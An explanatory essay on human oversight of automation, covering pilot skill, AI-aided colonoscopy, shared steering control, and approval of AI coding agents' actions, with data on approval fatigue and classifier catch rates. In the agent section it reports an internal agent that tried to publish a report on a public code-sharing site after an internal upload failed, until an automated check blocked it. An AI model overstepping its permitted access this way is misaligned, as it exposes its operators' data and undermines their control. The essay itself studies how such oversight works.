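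If Casner and co-authors are right, hand-flying by itself exercises the skill pilots are least likely to lose. A pilot who steers by hand while a computer shows the route on a map gets little practice at working out where the aircraft is. To practise that, pilots would sometimes have to fly without the map display as well. They would also tend to practise on easy days, because crews are supposed to hand-fly only when conditions permit. Automation, however, often disconnects on difficult days.

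Crews can use simulators to practise difficult situations, such as a stall at high altitude or conflicting airspeed readings, without endangering anyone. The Ammons experiment suggests that short, regular sessions might be enough to maintain manual control. Pilots forget procedures faster, which suggests spending more of the time on those. Neither result establishes how often a pilot should practise. An airline could find out by testing pilots at the start of each session, before they have warmed up, since they would have to take over without a warm-up in flight.

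Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The separate records are clearly useful, because a hospital that measures only aided performance can't notice a decline in unaided performance. The case for scheduling work without AI is less clear. The Polish centres already had days without AI, and the decline appeared on those days, so if AI caused the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

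Unaided work may also harm some patients. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, as in the randomised trials, and a clinic switches it off for 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies. The clinic will then miss adenomas in about 8 patients whom the AI would have helped. If this practice prevents a 6-point fall in unaided detection, it helps about 6 of every 100 patients examined while the AI is out of order. The AI would have to be out of order for about 135 of every 1,000 colonoscopies to make up for the 8 missed patients, which is far more downtime than any clinic would accept.

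Practising on recorded examinations would avoid that drawback. Practising on patients without the software would also avoid it if the software doesn't help experienced endoscopists, as in Norway. The harm from a missed adenoma is also uncertain, since many of the extra ones that AI finds are very small. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it.

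The programming trial suggests that people who are still learning should do the difficult parts of a task themselves. An employer could have new programmers attempt a problem before asking the assistant for code, or let the assistant explain ideas but not supply solutions. Both would probably take longer than leaving the whole task to the assistant, and a junior programmer with a deadline has good reason to choose the faster way. Neither policy is likely to work unless the employer allows time for it.

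### Skills people can safely give up

Van de Sande and colleagues are right that losing a skill can be harmless. They prefer to speak of "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give their attention to something else. For example, a doctor who no longer searches every frame for polyps might inspect hidden folds of the bowel more carefully. Van de Sande and colleagues go too far in claiming that the Polish study shows this happening, because it didn't measure what the doctors did with any attention they saved. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

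When automation is unavailable, people need the skill to do the work themselves only if the work can't wait. A clinic whose software breaks down can postpone most colonoscopies until the software works again. A pilot can't postpone a landing for long, so airlines have to keep pilots skilled at flying by hand or install a backup reliable enough to replace them.

A machine that gives wrong answers is harder to plan for, because people may need some of the old skill to notice the errors. Most adults can forget long division without harm, since another calculator is always available, but they still need enough feel for numbers to see that 19 times 21 can't be 3,990 if, say, someone pressed an extra key. In another letter to the journal about the Polish colonoscopy study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors who wait for the software's marks may miss growths it doesn't detect. Doctors can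 therefore stop searching for themselves only if the software finds nearly everything that matters.

Some skills also have to be learned before others. A programmer who never learns to debug simple code will probably struggle to judge a complicated system later, even if nobody debugs simple code by hand any more. A company that relies on its programmers to catch an AI's mistakes therefore can't give up debugging skills. It could if automatic tests caught those mistakes reliably, but then its safety would depend on the tests instead of the programmers.

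## Fluid cooperation: the ideal, and its test in shared steering

Most of the failures described so far begin when a person stops doing a task and later has to judge or resume it. Some researchers think designers should avoid that break. In their ideal, person and machine both keep working on the task and adjust to each other from moment to moment, so control shifts gradually, without a handover. People proposed this long before anyone could build it. Steering a car is one of the few tasks in which researchers have since compared this approach directly with taking turns.

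### From symbiosis to horse riding

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes an early version of the ideal. Licklider took the term "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree depends on one kind of insect for pollination, and the insect's larvae live and feed in the fig, so each needs the other.

Licklider, an American psychologist, tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs, then saw the answer as soon as they were done. He wanted a computer to do such work alongside him, fast enough to affect his next thought. The computers of the day were far too slow for this. If a commander needed a day with a programmer and then a week's wait for the machine, the battle would be over before he could begin the second step of planning.

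Licklider distinguished symbiosis from "semi-automatic" systems, in which people mainly do whatever engineers found infeasible to automate. Bainbridge made much the same complaint 23 years later. But Licklider also left very improbable situations to people, and people who only monitor a system handle those badly. His operators would instead set goals, form hypotheses and judge results throughout, so they would already be working on the problem when something improbable happened. That might prepare them better, but he had no data on it. He expected the partnership to last only until machines outdid people at most mental work, which he guessed could take anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

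Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to vehicles in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*. They ask the reader to imagine cycling to an appointment through a crowded, unfamiliar park. The cyclist can't steer and read a map at the same time, so keeps stopping. A policeman on a horse can look away, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel through the reins and saddle where it is going. If the horse is unsure of the way, it may slow down, which brings the rider's attention back.

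A rider can also vary how much to leave to the horse, either directing it closely on a tight rein or letting it pick its own path on a loose rein while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that tight and loose rein may be the two ends of a continuum. A vehicle that worked this way would need a control that pushes back against the driver's hand. The driver would grip it firmly to take charge and relax their grip to give the automation more freedom. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues proposed the same metaphor for highly automated aircraft.

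However, the metaphor assumes a good horse. The lane-keeping car at the roadworks might follow an old painted line into a barrier, which a horse wouldn't do. The 2003 report concedes that riding takes substantial training, that horses need watching even on routine outings, and that it would be premature to expect engineers to build anything as intelligent. De Winter and colleagues include the objection that horse riding may cause more injuries and deaths than any other recreational activity.

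### What each partner must be able to do

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and four co-authors asked what automation would need to be a "team player". They concluded that, besides agreeing to work together, partners must be able to predict each other's actions, be able to redirect each other, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that let each interpret what the other is doing. Flemisch and colleagues, who used the example of two people carrying a table, give a similar list and add that partners need a way to settle conflicts. They point out that two agents can share control without cooperating enough. For example, the two people could each hold an end of the table but pull towards different doors.

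Force on a steering wheel meets some of these requirements better than others. It works well for redirection, because a driver who disagrees can turn the wheel, and a driver drifting out of the lane can feel the wheel turn back. It helps somewhat with prediction, since the driver can feel a turn as it starts. It does little for common ground, because a pull to the left feels the same whether the software has detected an obstacle on the right or misidentified an old marking as the edge of the lane. Likewise, the software can measure the driver's resistance at the wheel, but resistance alone doesn't show whether the driver has seen a hazard or is reaching for a drink.

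Driver and car can also cooperate over whole manoeuvres. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes a horse-inspired design and another, Conduct-by-Wire, in which the driver delegates manoeuvres to the car through a special interface. Selecting "change lane" states an intention that the software could only infer from a push on the wheel.

Thomas Sheridan helped to define shared and traded control in 1978. According to de Winter and colleagues, he asked in 1995 whether "human-centred automation" contradicts itself, since a system might be automatic only to the degree that it isn't centred on a human. He also argued that people's input can be slow and unreliable. For this reason, the designers of high-speed trains and nuclear power plants keep operators out of the control loop in critical situations.

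The charge of contradiction holds only if human control and automation lie at opposite ends of one scale, which Shneiderman denies. A haptic steering wheel looks like a counterexample to that scale, because the software plans all of the steering and the driver can still overrule any of it. Sheridan's point about unreliable input is harder to answer, because a driver who can correct any of the software's errors can also spoil any of its correct actions. Experiments are needed to determine which happens more often.

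### How a shared steering wheel works

In haptic shared control, software uses the car's position and any obstacles it has detected to plan a path and calculate the steering angle needed to follow it. If the steering wheel is at a different angle, a motor on the steering column turns it towards the planned one. The driver feels the torque and either goes along with it or resists. The software then plans a new path from the car's new position.

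Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, give the rule their motor followed:

τ(t) = kₚ [θₐ(t) − θ(t)] + kᵢ ∫ [θₐ(s) − θ(s)] ds

Here τ is the motor's torque command, θₐ is the planned steering angle and θ is the actual one. The first term is proportional to the current gap between the two angles, like the pull of a spring. The second term adds up the gap over time since the wheel last settled at the planned angle. The constants kₚ and kᵢ set the strength of each term.

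The second term makes the wheel push harder the longer a disagreement lasts. In this experiment kₚ was 40 and kᵢ was 80, in units that convert an angle in radians into a motor voltage. If the driver holds the wheel 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the planned angle, the command starts at 4 volts and reaches 8 after half a second and 12 after a second. A driver who wants to hold that angle must keep pushing harder until the software changes its plan. The software planned a new path every 0.3 seconds and took the current steering angle into account, so that its plan would tend to follow the driver's intention.

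The driver's counterpart to these constants is the stiffness of their arms. To override the motor, the driver tightens their grip and tenses opposing muscles, which makes the wheel harder to move. To yield, the driver relaxes while keeping both hands on the wheel. Engineers call this resistance to movement *impedance*. If we treat both partners as simple springs and ignore the second term, the wheel settles at the average of the two intended angles, weighted by stiffness. Suppose the driver wants 10 degrees left and the automation plans 10 degrees right. If the two are equally stiff, the wheel stays straight. If the driver is three times as stiff, it settles at 5 degrees left.

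This averaging smooths out small errors by either the driver or the automation when they roughly agree, but it is dangerous when their plans are each good but incompatible. If they are steering around opposite sides of an obstacle, the average of their plans leads into it.

A designer also has to choose how strong the motor should be. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes an early lane-keeping system that supplied about 80 per cent of the steering force and left the rest to the driver. A stronger motor steers better when the driver isn't paying attention, but is harder to overrule when the software is wrong. Some designs keep the driver and motor from pushing against each other by having a computer blend their inputs before they reach the road wheels. The driver's hands are then no longer directly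 coupled to the steering, so the driver loses the main channel through which haptic sharing is meant to inform them.

### Obstacles that only one of them could see

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether a driver and a machine can each compensate for what the other fails to detect. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle along an 850-metre track at a constant 36 kilometres an hour. Each run lasted about 90 seconds and had ten obstacles, placed on the centreline 40 to 50 metres apart. Each obstacle appeared when the vehicle came within 40 metres of it, leaving the driver about four seconds to avoid it.

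In each run, the experimenters hid two obstacles from the driver and a different two from the automation. Both could detect the other six. The drivers knew this would happen, but not which obstacles would be missing or when. They used three schemes for combining human and machine:

- In haptic shared control, the driver kept both hands on the wheel while the motor steered as described above.
- In autopilot, the automation steered, and the driver pressed a button on the wheel to take over or give back control.
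- In active safety, the driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision.

Each driver did three runs with each scheme, so the drivers met 330 obstacles per scheme. They hit the following numbers:

| Scheme | Both could detect it (198) | Hidden from driver (66) | Hidden from automation (66) | All (330) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haptic shared control | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 (1.8%) |
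| Autopilot | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 | 19 | 0 | 22 (6.7%) |

Drivers without automation hit 20 per cent of the obstacles, and so did the automation without a driver. All three combinations did much better than either alone, which is complementarity. But the experimenters built the 20 per cent into the design. Two obstacles in ten were invisible to the drivers, who on their own hit all of those and none of the others. The experiment is good evidence that partners can cover for each other when each has a serious blind spot that the other lacks, but it doesn't show how often real drivers and software have such blind spots.

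The three schemes did not differ significantly in collisions overall. Haptic sharing had only four fewer than autopilot, which could easily be chance. The schemes differed clearly only when the driver could not see the obstacle. Drivers hit 29 per cent of these obstacles with active safety, compared with 6 per cent with autopilot and 5 per cent with haptic sharing. The experimenters observed that drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel when the automation suddenly turned it, so they held the vehicle on course towards an obstacle they did not know was there. With autopilot, the automation was already steering and the drivers let it continue.

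The obstacles that the automation missed are the important test of the human-in-the-loop assumption. Drivers avoided nearly all of them under every scheme, and haptic sharing was no better than the other schemes at preventing collisions. This is one of the better results for human involvement, but three advantages explain it, and most people who monitor automation have none of them. The drivers knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every run, they could see those obstacles plainly, and each run lasted only 90 seconds.

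Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic sharing gave "the best overall team performance", partly because of how drivers went around the obstacles they avoided. With haptic sharing, drivers began to swerve 0.86 metres earlier than with autopilot and strayed 0.15 metres less from the centreline on average. Both differences were barely significant. At this speed, the car covers 0.86 metres in less than a tenth of a second. A smaller swerve is also not always better, because the car passes closer to the obstacle.

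The pairs also hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both partners could detect, while drivers alone and the automation alone hit none of these. A partner can therefore cause collisions as well as prevent them, and the balance depends on how often faults occur. Pairs using haptic sharing hit 1 of the 198 obstacles that both partners could detect. If that rate held on the road, and a driver alone failed to detect one obstacle in 1,000, sharing would cause about five collisions per 1,000 obstacles to prevent one. One collision is far too few to estimate the rate, and drivers who don't expect constant faults may struggle with the wheel less. But an experiment in which 40 per cent of obstacles are hidden from one partner will make sharing look more useful than it would be for partners who rarely fail to detect an obstacle.

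### The case for sharing

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* grew out of a debate that its three authors had held in front of their students for about ten years. In the published version, Abbink argues for haptic sharing, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer acts as referee.

Abbink thinks that as long as the law makes the driver responsible for stepping in at any time, the driver should keep steering throughout. A driver with both hands on a moving wheel feels what the automation is doing and can learn where it goes wrong. The driver can also correct it without switching it off, and can react by reflex at once. He adds that shared and traded control can use the same sensors and software, so a company can choose shared control without giving up any technology. He would prefer traded control if automation became reliable enough for manufacturers to accept responsibility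 while it was on.

His best evidence on failures comes from the 2008 paper. Flemisch and colleagues had ten people drive a simulator on a winding road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, using a side stick instead of a wheel. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve. Five people were using a mode in which the automation did most of the steering, but they had to keep hold of the stick and add some force in bends. They all stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the oncoming lane. The other five, who were using full automation and could take their hands off the stick, all left the road.

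Chance alone would produce a split this extreme about once in 126 such experiments, so the difference is probably real despite the small numbers. However, the 2008 paper says its data are preliminary and should be used with caution. The debate also describes the failure as silent, but the original paper reports an acoustic warning, so the drivers who left the road had heard an alarm and still did not recover in time. This makes the result stronger evidence against sudden handovers in a bend, but weaker evidence that sharing control helps drivers detect unannounced failures.

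The comparison also leaves it unclear which feature of shared control helped. The successful drivers had their hands on the stick and were already applying some force to it. A fairer comparison would have been with drivers who had to keep their hands on the stick while the automation did all the steering. If they had also stayed on the road, the benefit would have come from having their hands in place, and a carmaker could provide it without shared control.

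Abbink also cites a simulator study by Mulder and co-authors (2012), in which drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than either drivers steering alone or the guidance system with nobody holding the wheel. The result is modest because the guidance motor was deliberately weak, and an automatic steering system built to work alone would have been harder to outperform.

### The case against sharing

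De Winter replies that haptic sharing improves ordinary driving very little. In a simulator study by Melman and co-authors (2017), drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. On a wider road in another study, guidance reduced the distance from 23 centimetres to about 15. In one study of car-following, drivers with a haptic pedal did slightly worse than drivers without one. Ordinary automation is better than people at both lane-keeping and car-following, so de Winter sees no reason to keep a person involved for precision.

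This objection is partly misdirected, because Abbink and his co-authors have said that haptic sharing is meant to let people catch the automation's errors, not to improve performance. But if the everyday benefits are so small, the case for sharing depends on what happens when automation fails, and there is much less evidence about that.

Drivers may also offset the benefit by taking more risks. In the Melman study, they averaged 113.3 kilometres an hour with haptic guidance and 105.7 without it. A car at the higher speed carries about 15 per cent more kinetic energy into a crash, and a 1.3-centimetre gain in precision seems too small to justify that. In the same study, drivers no longer sped up when the guidance faded above a set speed. De Winter would rather have the car limit its own speed.

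Conflicts between the driver and the software are harder to prevent through design. If the driver wants to overtake and the software is set to stay in the lane, they steer against each other. Software can try to predict what the driver intends, but it will sometimes be wrong. De Winter cites a study of commercially available cars in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found the lane-keeping uncomfortable. Annoying assistance, like false alarms, leads drivers to switch the system off, and they then get no benefit from it.

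Shared steering doesn't necessarily keep drivers informed, either. When the driver and the software agree, the force on the wheel may be too weak to feel, so the driver can't tell whether the system is on. Commercial systems therefore use status lights and warn drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. One study found that Volvo's system increased drivers' workload compared with manual driving. Petermeijer adds that after long use, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else. As of 2022, there was little evidence on whether physical involvement keeps people mentally involved.

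Shared control could either preserve or erode driving skill. Abbink expects people who keep steering to remain good at it. De Winter points to research on learning movements, which has found that physically guiding someone's hand doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. This is plausible, because a learner whose errors the machine corrects gets less practice at correcting them. But the finding may not apply to people who already know how to drive, and de Winter admits that nobody knows whether sharing or trading control harms skill more over the years.

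Some evidence suggests that guidance can also help drivers learn. In *Special issue on shared and cooperative control*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) introduce work by the engineer Takahiro Wada on a haptic parking system, which he designed to assist drivers and develop their skill at the same time. According to the editorial, his paper demonstrates that the system does both. If so, the harm to learning depends on how a designer provides the guidance. But parking is a short, slow manoeuvre, so success there is weak evidence of how guidance on every journey would affect a driver's skill.

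### An estimate for emergencies

De Winter's strongest argument concerns emergencies and uses a different simulator experiment (Bhardwaj, Lu et al., 2020), in which a car had to steer around a pedestrian. Under full automation, the experimenters disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels, so the driver could not interfere. Under haptic sharing, the driver and the motor steered together, with either strong or weak guidance. In some trials the experimenters made the automation steer into oncoming traffic, and in others they made it do nothing.

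From these results, de Winter estimated how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the other 1 per cent:

| Arrangement | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
| --- | --- |
| Full automation | 10 |
| Haptic sharing, strong guidance | 55 |
| Haptic sharing, weak guidance | 228 |

The 99 per cent figure is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it much. The automation is wrong in only 10 of the 1,000 cases. Even if drivers with strong guidance crashed in all 10, their other 45 collisions happened while the automation was steering correctly. With weak guidance, at least 218 of the 228 collisions did. Perfect automation would therefore eliminate the collisions under full automation but still leave at least 45 with strong guidance. Most of the collisions under shared control happened because drivers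 did not steer enough or resisted a correct swerve.

De Winter also considered a much less reliable machine that steers correctly in only 75 per cent of emergencies. Full automation would then cause 250 collisions in 1,000 emergencies, and he reports that haptic sharing would still cause more. This implies that drivers could rarely stop the strong motor when it was wrong. Sharing can fail in an emergency because a strong motor is hard to overrule, and it can also fail with a weak motor, which needs the driver's help.

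A more serious gap in the estimate is that all 1,000 cases are real emergencies. Automatic steering must also do nothing during ordinary driving, and it may swerve when there is nothing to avoid. At 75 per cent reliability, the system makes one harmful swerve for every three correct ones. Suppose a car meets an emergency that calls for steering once every 300,000 kilometres. A system that handled every emergency correctly, but also swerved into traffic once every 900,000 kilometres of ordinary driving, would have the same ratio, yet it would be 100 per cent reliable by de Winter's measure. To compare the schemes properly, a carmaker would need to know how often the system acts when it shouldn't, and how often drivers could stop it.

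The estimate also leaves out the trials in which the automation did nothing, where full automation led to more collisions than haptic sharing. It is at least as easy to imagine a system missing a pedestrian as steering into traffic. If such misses made up a large part of the failures, the gap between the schemes would change, though the estimate doesn't show by how much.

Abbink would exclude automatic emergency braking and steering from the debate because they act only when a person could no longer respond in time, and nobody drives carelessly because of them. De Winter accuses him of defining away a counterexample. Abbink has the stronger argument about definitions, since sharing and trading concern tasks that either partner could do. But de Winter is right that anyone who wants fewer road deaths should care about the counterexample, however it is classified. The estimate is a good reason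 to let machines handle some emergencies alone, but it isn't evidence about the hours of ordinary driving in between, when people stop paying attention.

De Winter's wider claim that human error causes nearly all accidents is weaker. Petermeijer points out that the law holds drivers responsible for controlling their cars, so almost any crash in a car that works as designed will count as the driver's error. The share of crashes blamed on human error also doesn't show how many of them automation would have prevented, or how many new ones it would cause.

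### Where each arrangement fits

Petermeijer thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how well automation handles its surroundings. De Winter assumes it can already drive more safely than people in many places and will soon do so in more. Abbink assumes it will have trouble with anything moderately complicated for a long time.

Traded control works well when the road is simple and the car can detect its own limits well ahead, because the car can then warn the driver early to take over, and a driver with plenty of time rarely makes a mistake. If trouble can arise at any moment, as in a town, nobody knows in advance how much time the driver will have, so the driver should already be steering, or at least keep their hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, Petermeijer expects that even shared control would fail and the driver would have to steer alone.

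This is a sensible division, and all three authors could accept it, though they say themselves that it is still a hypothesis. It also doesn't help with limits that the car doesn't detect. The old markings at the roadworks, for example, may be on a simple, well-mapped motorway, where traded control would seem the right choice.

In 2022 there was little direct evidence to test the proposal, as only a few studies had compared shared and traded control side by side, and most results came from simulators. One exception was a test-track study by Petermeijer and co-authors, in which the same software guided a car close past a parked one in both conditions. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With haptic sharing, they steered a little wider and felt the wheel push back, but the automation stayed on. Drivers preferred sharing, which supports its use for small,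 frequent disagreements of this kind. However, the test did not include a dangerous failure, and preferences can change after a few months of driving with such a wheel.

A carmaker could also use haptic guidance for ordinary driving and automatic steering for emergencies. But the obstacle experiment suggests that drivers might block the emergency steering. Drivers with active safety held on to the wheel when the automation steered to avoid an obstacle, and hit 19 of the 66 obstacles they could not see. Disconnecting the wheel for those few seconds would prevent this, but drivers would then be unable to stop a mistaken swerve.

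## Approving the actions of AI agents

Haptic sharing needs a control that a person and a machine can hold at the same time. An AI agent, a system in which a language model carries out many steps with software tools, usually has no such control. A programmer might tell a coding agent to fix a login page, and the agent then searches files, edits code, runs commands and tests the result. The programmer can approve each step, watch the agent work, or check the finished work. Most of the evidence on how well these kinds of oversight work comes from coding agents.

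### How an agent differs from an autopilot

A pilot can check an autopilot by comparing the altimeter reading with the altitude it was set to hold. An agent's user often has no such reference, because two good programmers might fix the same login page quite differently. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can't list in advance everything an agent might do. Testing before release therefore can't cover every failure, and someone has to judge the agent's actions as it works.

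The user also has to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that the actions may have effects that never appear in the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, which someone reading only the agent's finished code would not have known about.

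The full record of a task includes the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose and what each tool returned. This record is long and grows faster than most people can read, and the agent's own summary may be wrong. Even a single request for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not tell the user enough (a few cases involved both). For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

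The overseer of a coding agent is usually the person who wants the work done. A programmer with a deadline gets the feature sooner by clicking "approve", but the company bears most of the harm if the command deletes customer data. Because of this conflict of interest, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

### Approving, reviewing and interrupting

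A user who approves each step can stop an irreversible action before it happens. But many steps can each look sensible and still add up to a bad change, which is hard to notice when reviewing them one at a time.

A reviewer who waits until the agent has finished can see the whole change and run tests on it, but cannot prevent harm the agent has already done, such as deleting a database. Code that someone else wrote is also hard to understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites interviews by Dhanorkar and co-authors in which developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

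A user who monitors the agent can stop a misguided approach after two minutes instead of two hours, without answering every approval request. But a destructive command can finish before anyone reads it, and the user has to keep watching an agent that is usually right, which leads to complacency.

In practice, people mix these methods. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that people set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens or review it afterwards, depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review.

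### How many requests can a person read?

Suppose an agent makes 60 requests an hour and the user needs 30 seconds to read and judge each one. The user would spend half of every hour reviewing requests. At 300 requests an hour, the same care would take two and a half hours for every hour the agent works, and a user who did nothing else would have 12 seconds for each request. These figures are illustrative, but several agents working in parallel could easily produce the higher load.

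Participants in a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), faced a similar load. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as working out where the system was weak and concentrating on borderline grades.

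Asking for more approvals can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not an experiment on people. To take invented rates, a reviewer might catch 10 per cent of dangerous requests when there are 300 requests an hour and 60 per cent when there are 30. If five of the 300 are dangerous, the reviewer catches 0.5 of them on average. If software forwards only 30 requests, including four of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 2.4. At these rates, forwarding only 30 is safer as long as they include more than one in six of the dangerous requests.

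### What users do

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent.

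A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent are harmless. The number of users who have stopped reviewing is better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62 per cent of users have at some time used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

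In a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with at least 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user stops it, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to the summary on jc-aiwiki.

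Both changes make sense if people move from approving to monitoring as they learn what the agent does badly. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. But these are averages over groups, so the people who approve automatically may not be those who interrupt. People who dislike the tool also tend to leave before their 750th session. Anthropic points out, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may just be changing a default they never wanted. More interruptions don't necessarily mean more caught errors, since people also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds.

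### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic's August post reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. A classifier, a separate program that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

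The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Even with their low overall catch rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but they tended to miss the same commands.

The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster than others from the start.

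The 13.6 per cent catch rate may not hold for working programmers. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not have harmed their own work. Anthropic also sells the product and was arguing for the new default, and the comparison does not include a false-alarm rate for the classifier. Still, real users could do much better than the testers and miss most dangerous commands.

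Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those using manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions may not resemble other sessions.

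However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Many of those rejections may reflect taste, but they show that people who approve commands with little scrutiny still exercise judgement on questions they care about and can understand.

### When code outruns its reviewers

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on and approve before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

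| Measure | Earlier | End of study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment in review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer doubled, though He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain linked to AI use is smaller, about 1.5 times. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99, much faster than output grew.

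Code quality did not visibly collapse. The merge rate fell only a little, and reverts (which undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code.

That is decent evidence against a sudden surge in obvious defects, but weak evidence of how well people reviewed. A merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become lenient. A revert requires someone to notice the fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The revert rate is also an insensitive measure. Suppose 2 per cent of pull requests are reverts and human review used to stop one serious defect in every 200. If the company dropped human review and later reverted every one of those defects, the share would rise only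 to about 2.5 per cent, an increase that ordinary variation could hide. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much.

Reviewers at this company did not neglect AI-written code in particular. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9 per cent more comments. Overload seems a better explanation than misplaced trust. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports data from 224 organisations that fit this explanation fairly well. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate for code with traceable AI use and to 46 per cent for other code. AI pull requests in these organisations were reviewed less often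 than others, though, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

Studies of open-source projects differ on how much review pull requests involving AI receive. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from humans.

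*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's reviews of agent pull requests, for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The share approved rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Reviewers also commented less on agents' code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that they were inspecting it less. But the study can't rule out that the code improved, which would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents received updates that year, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

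### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

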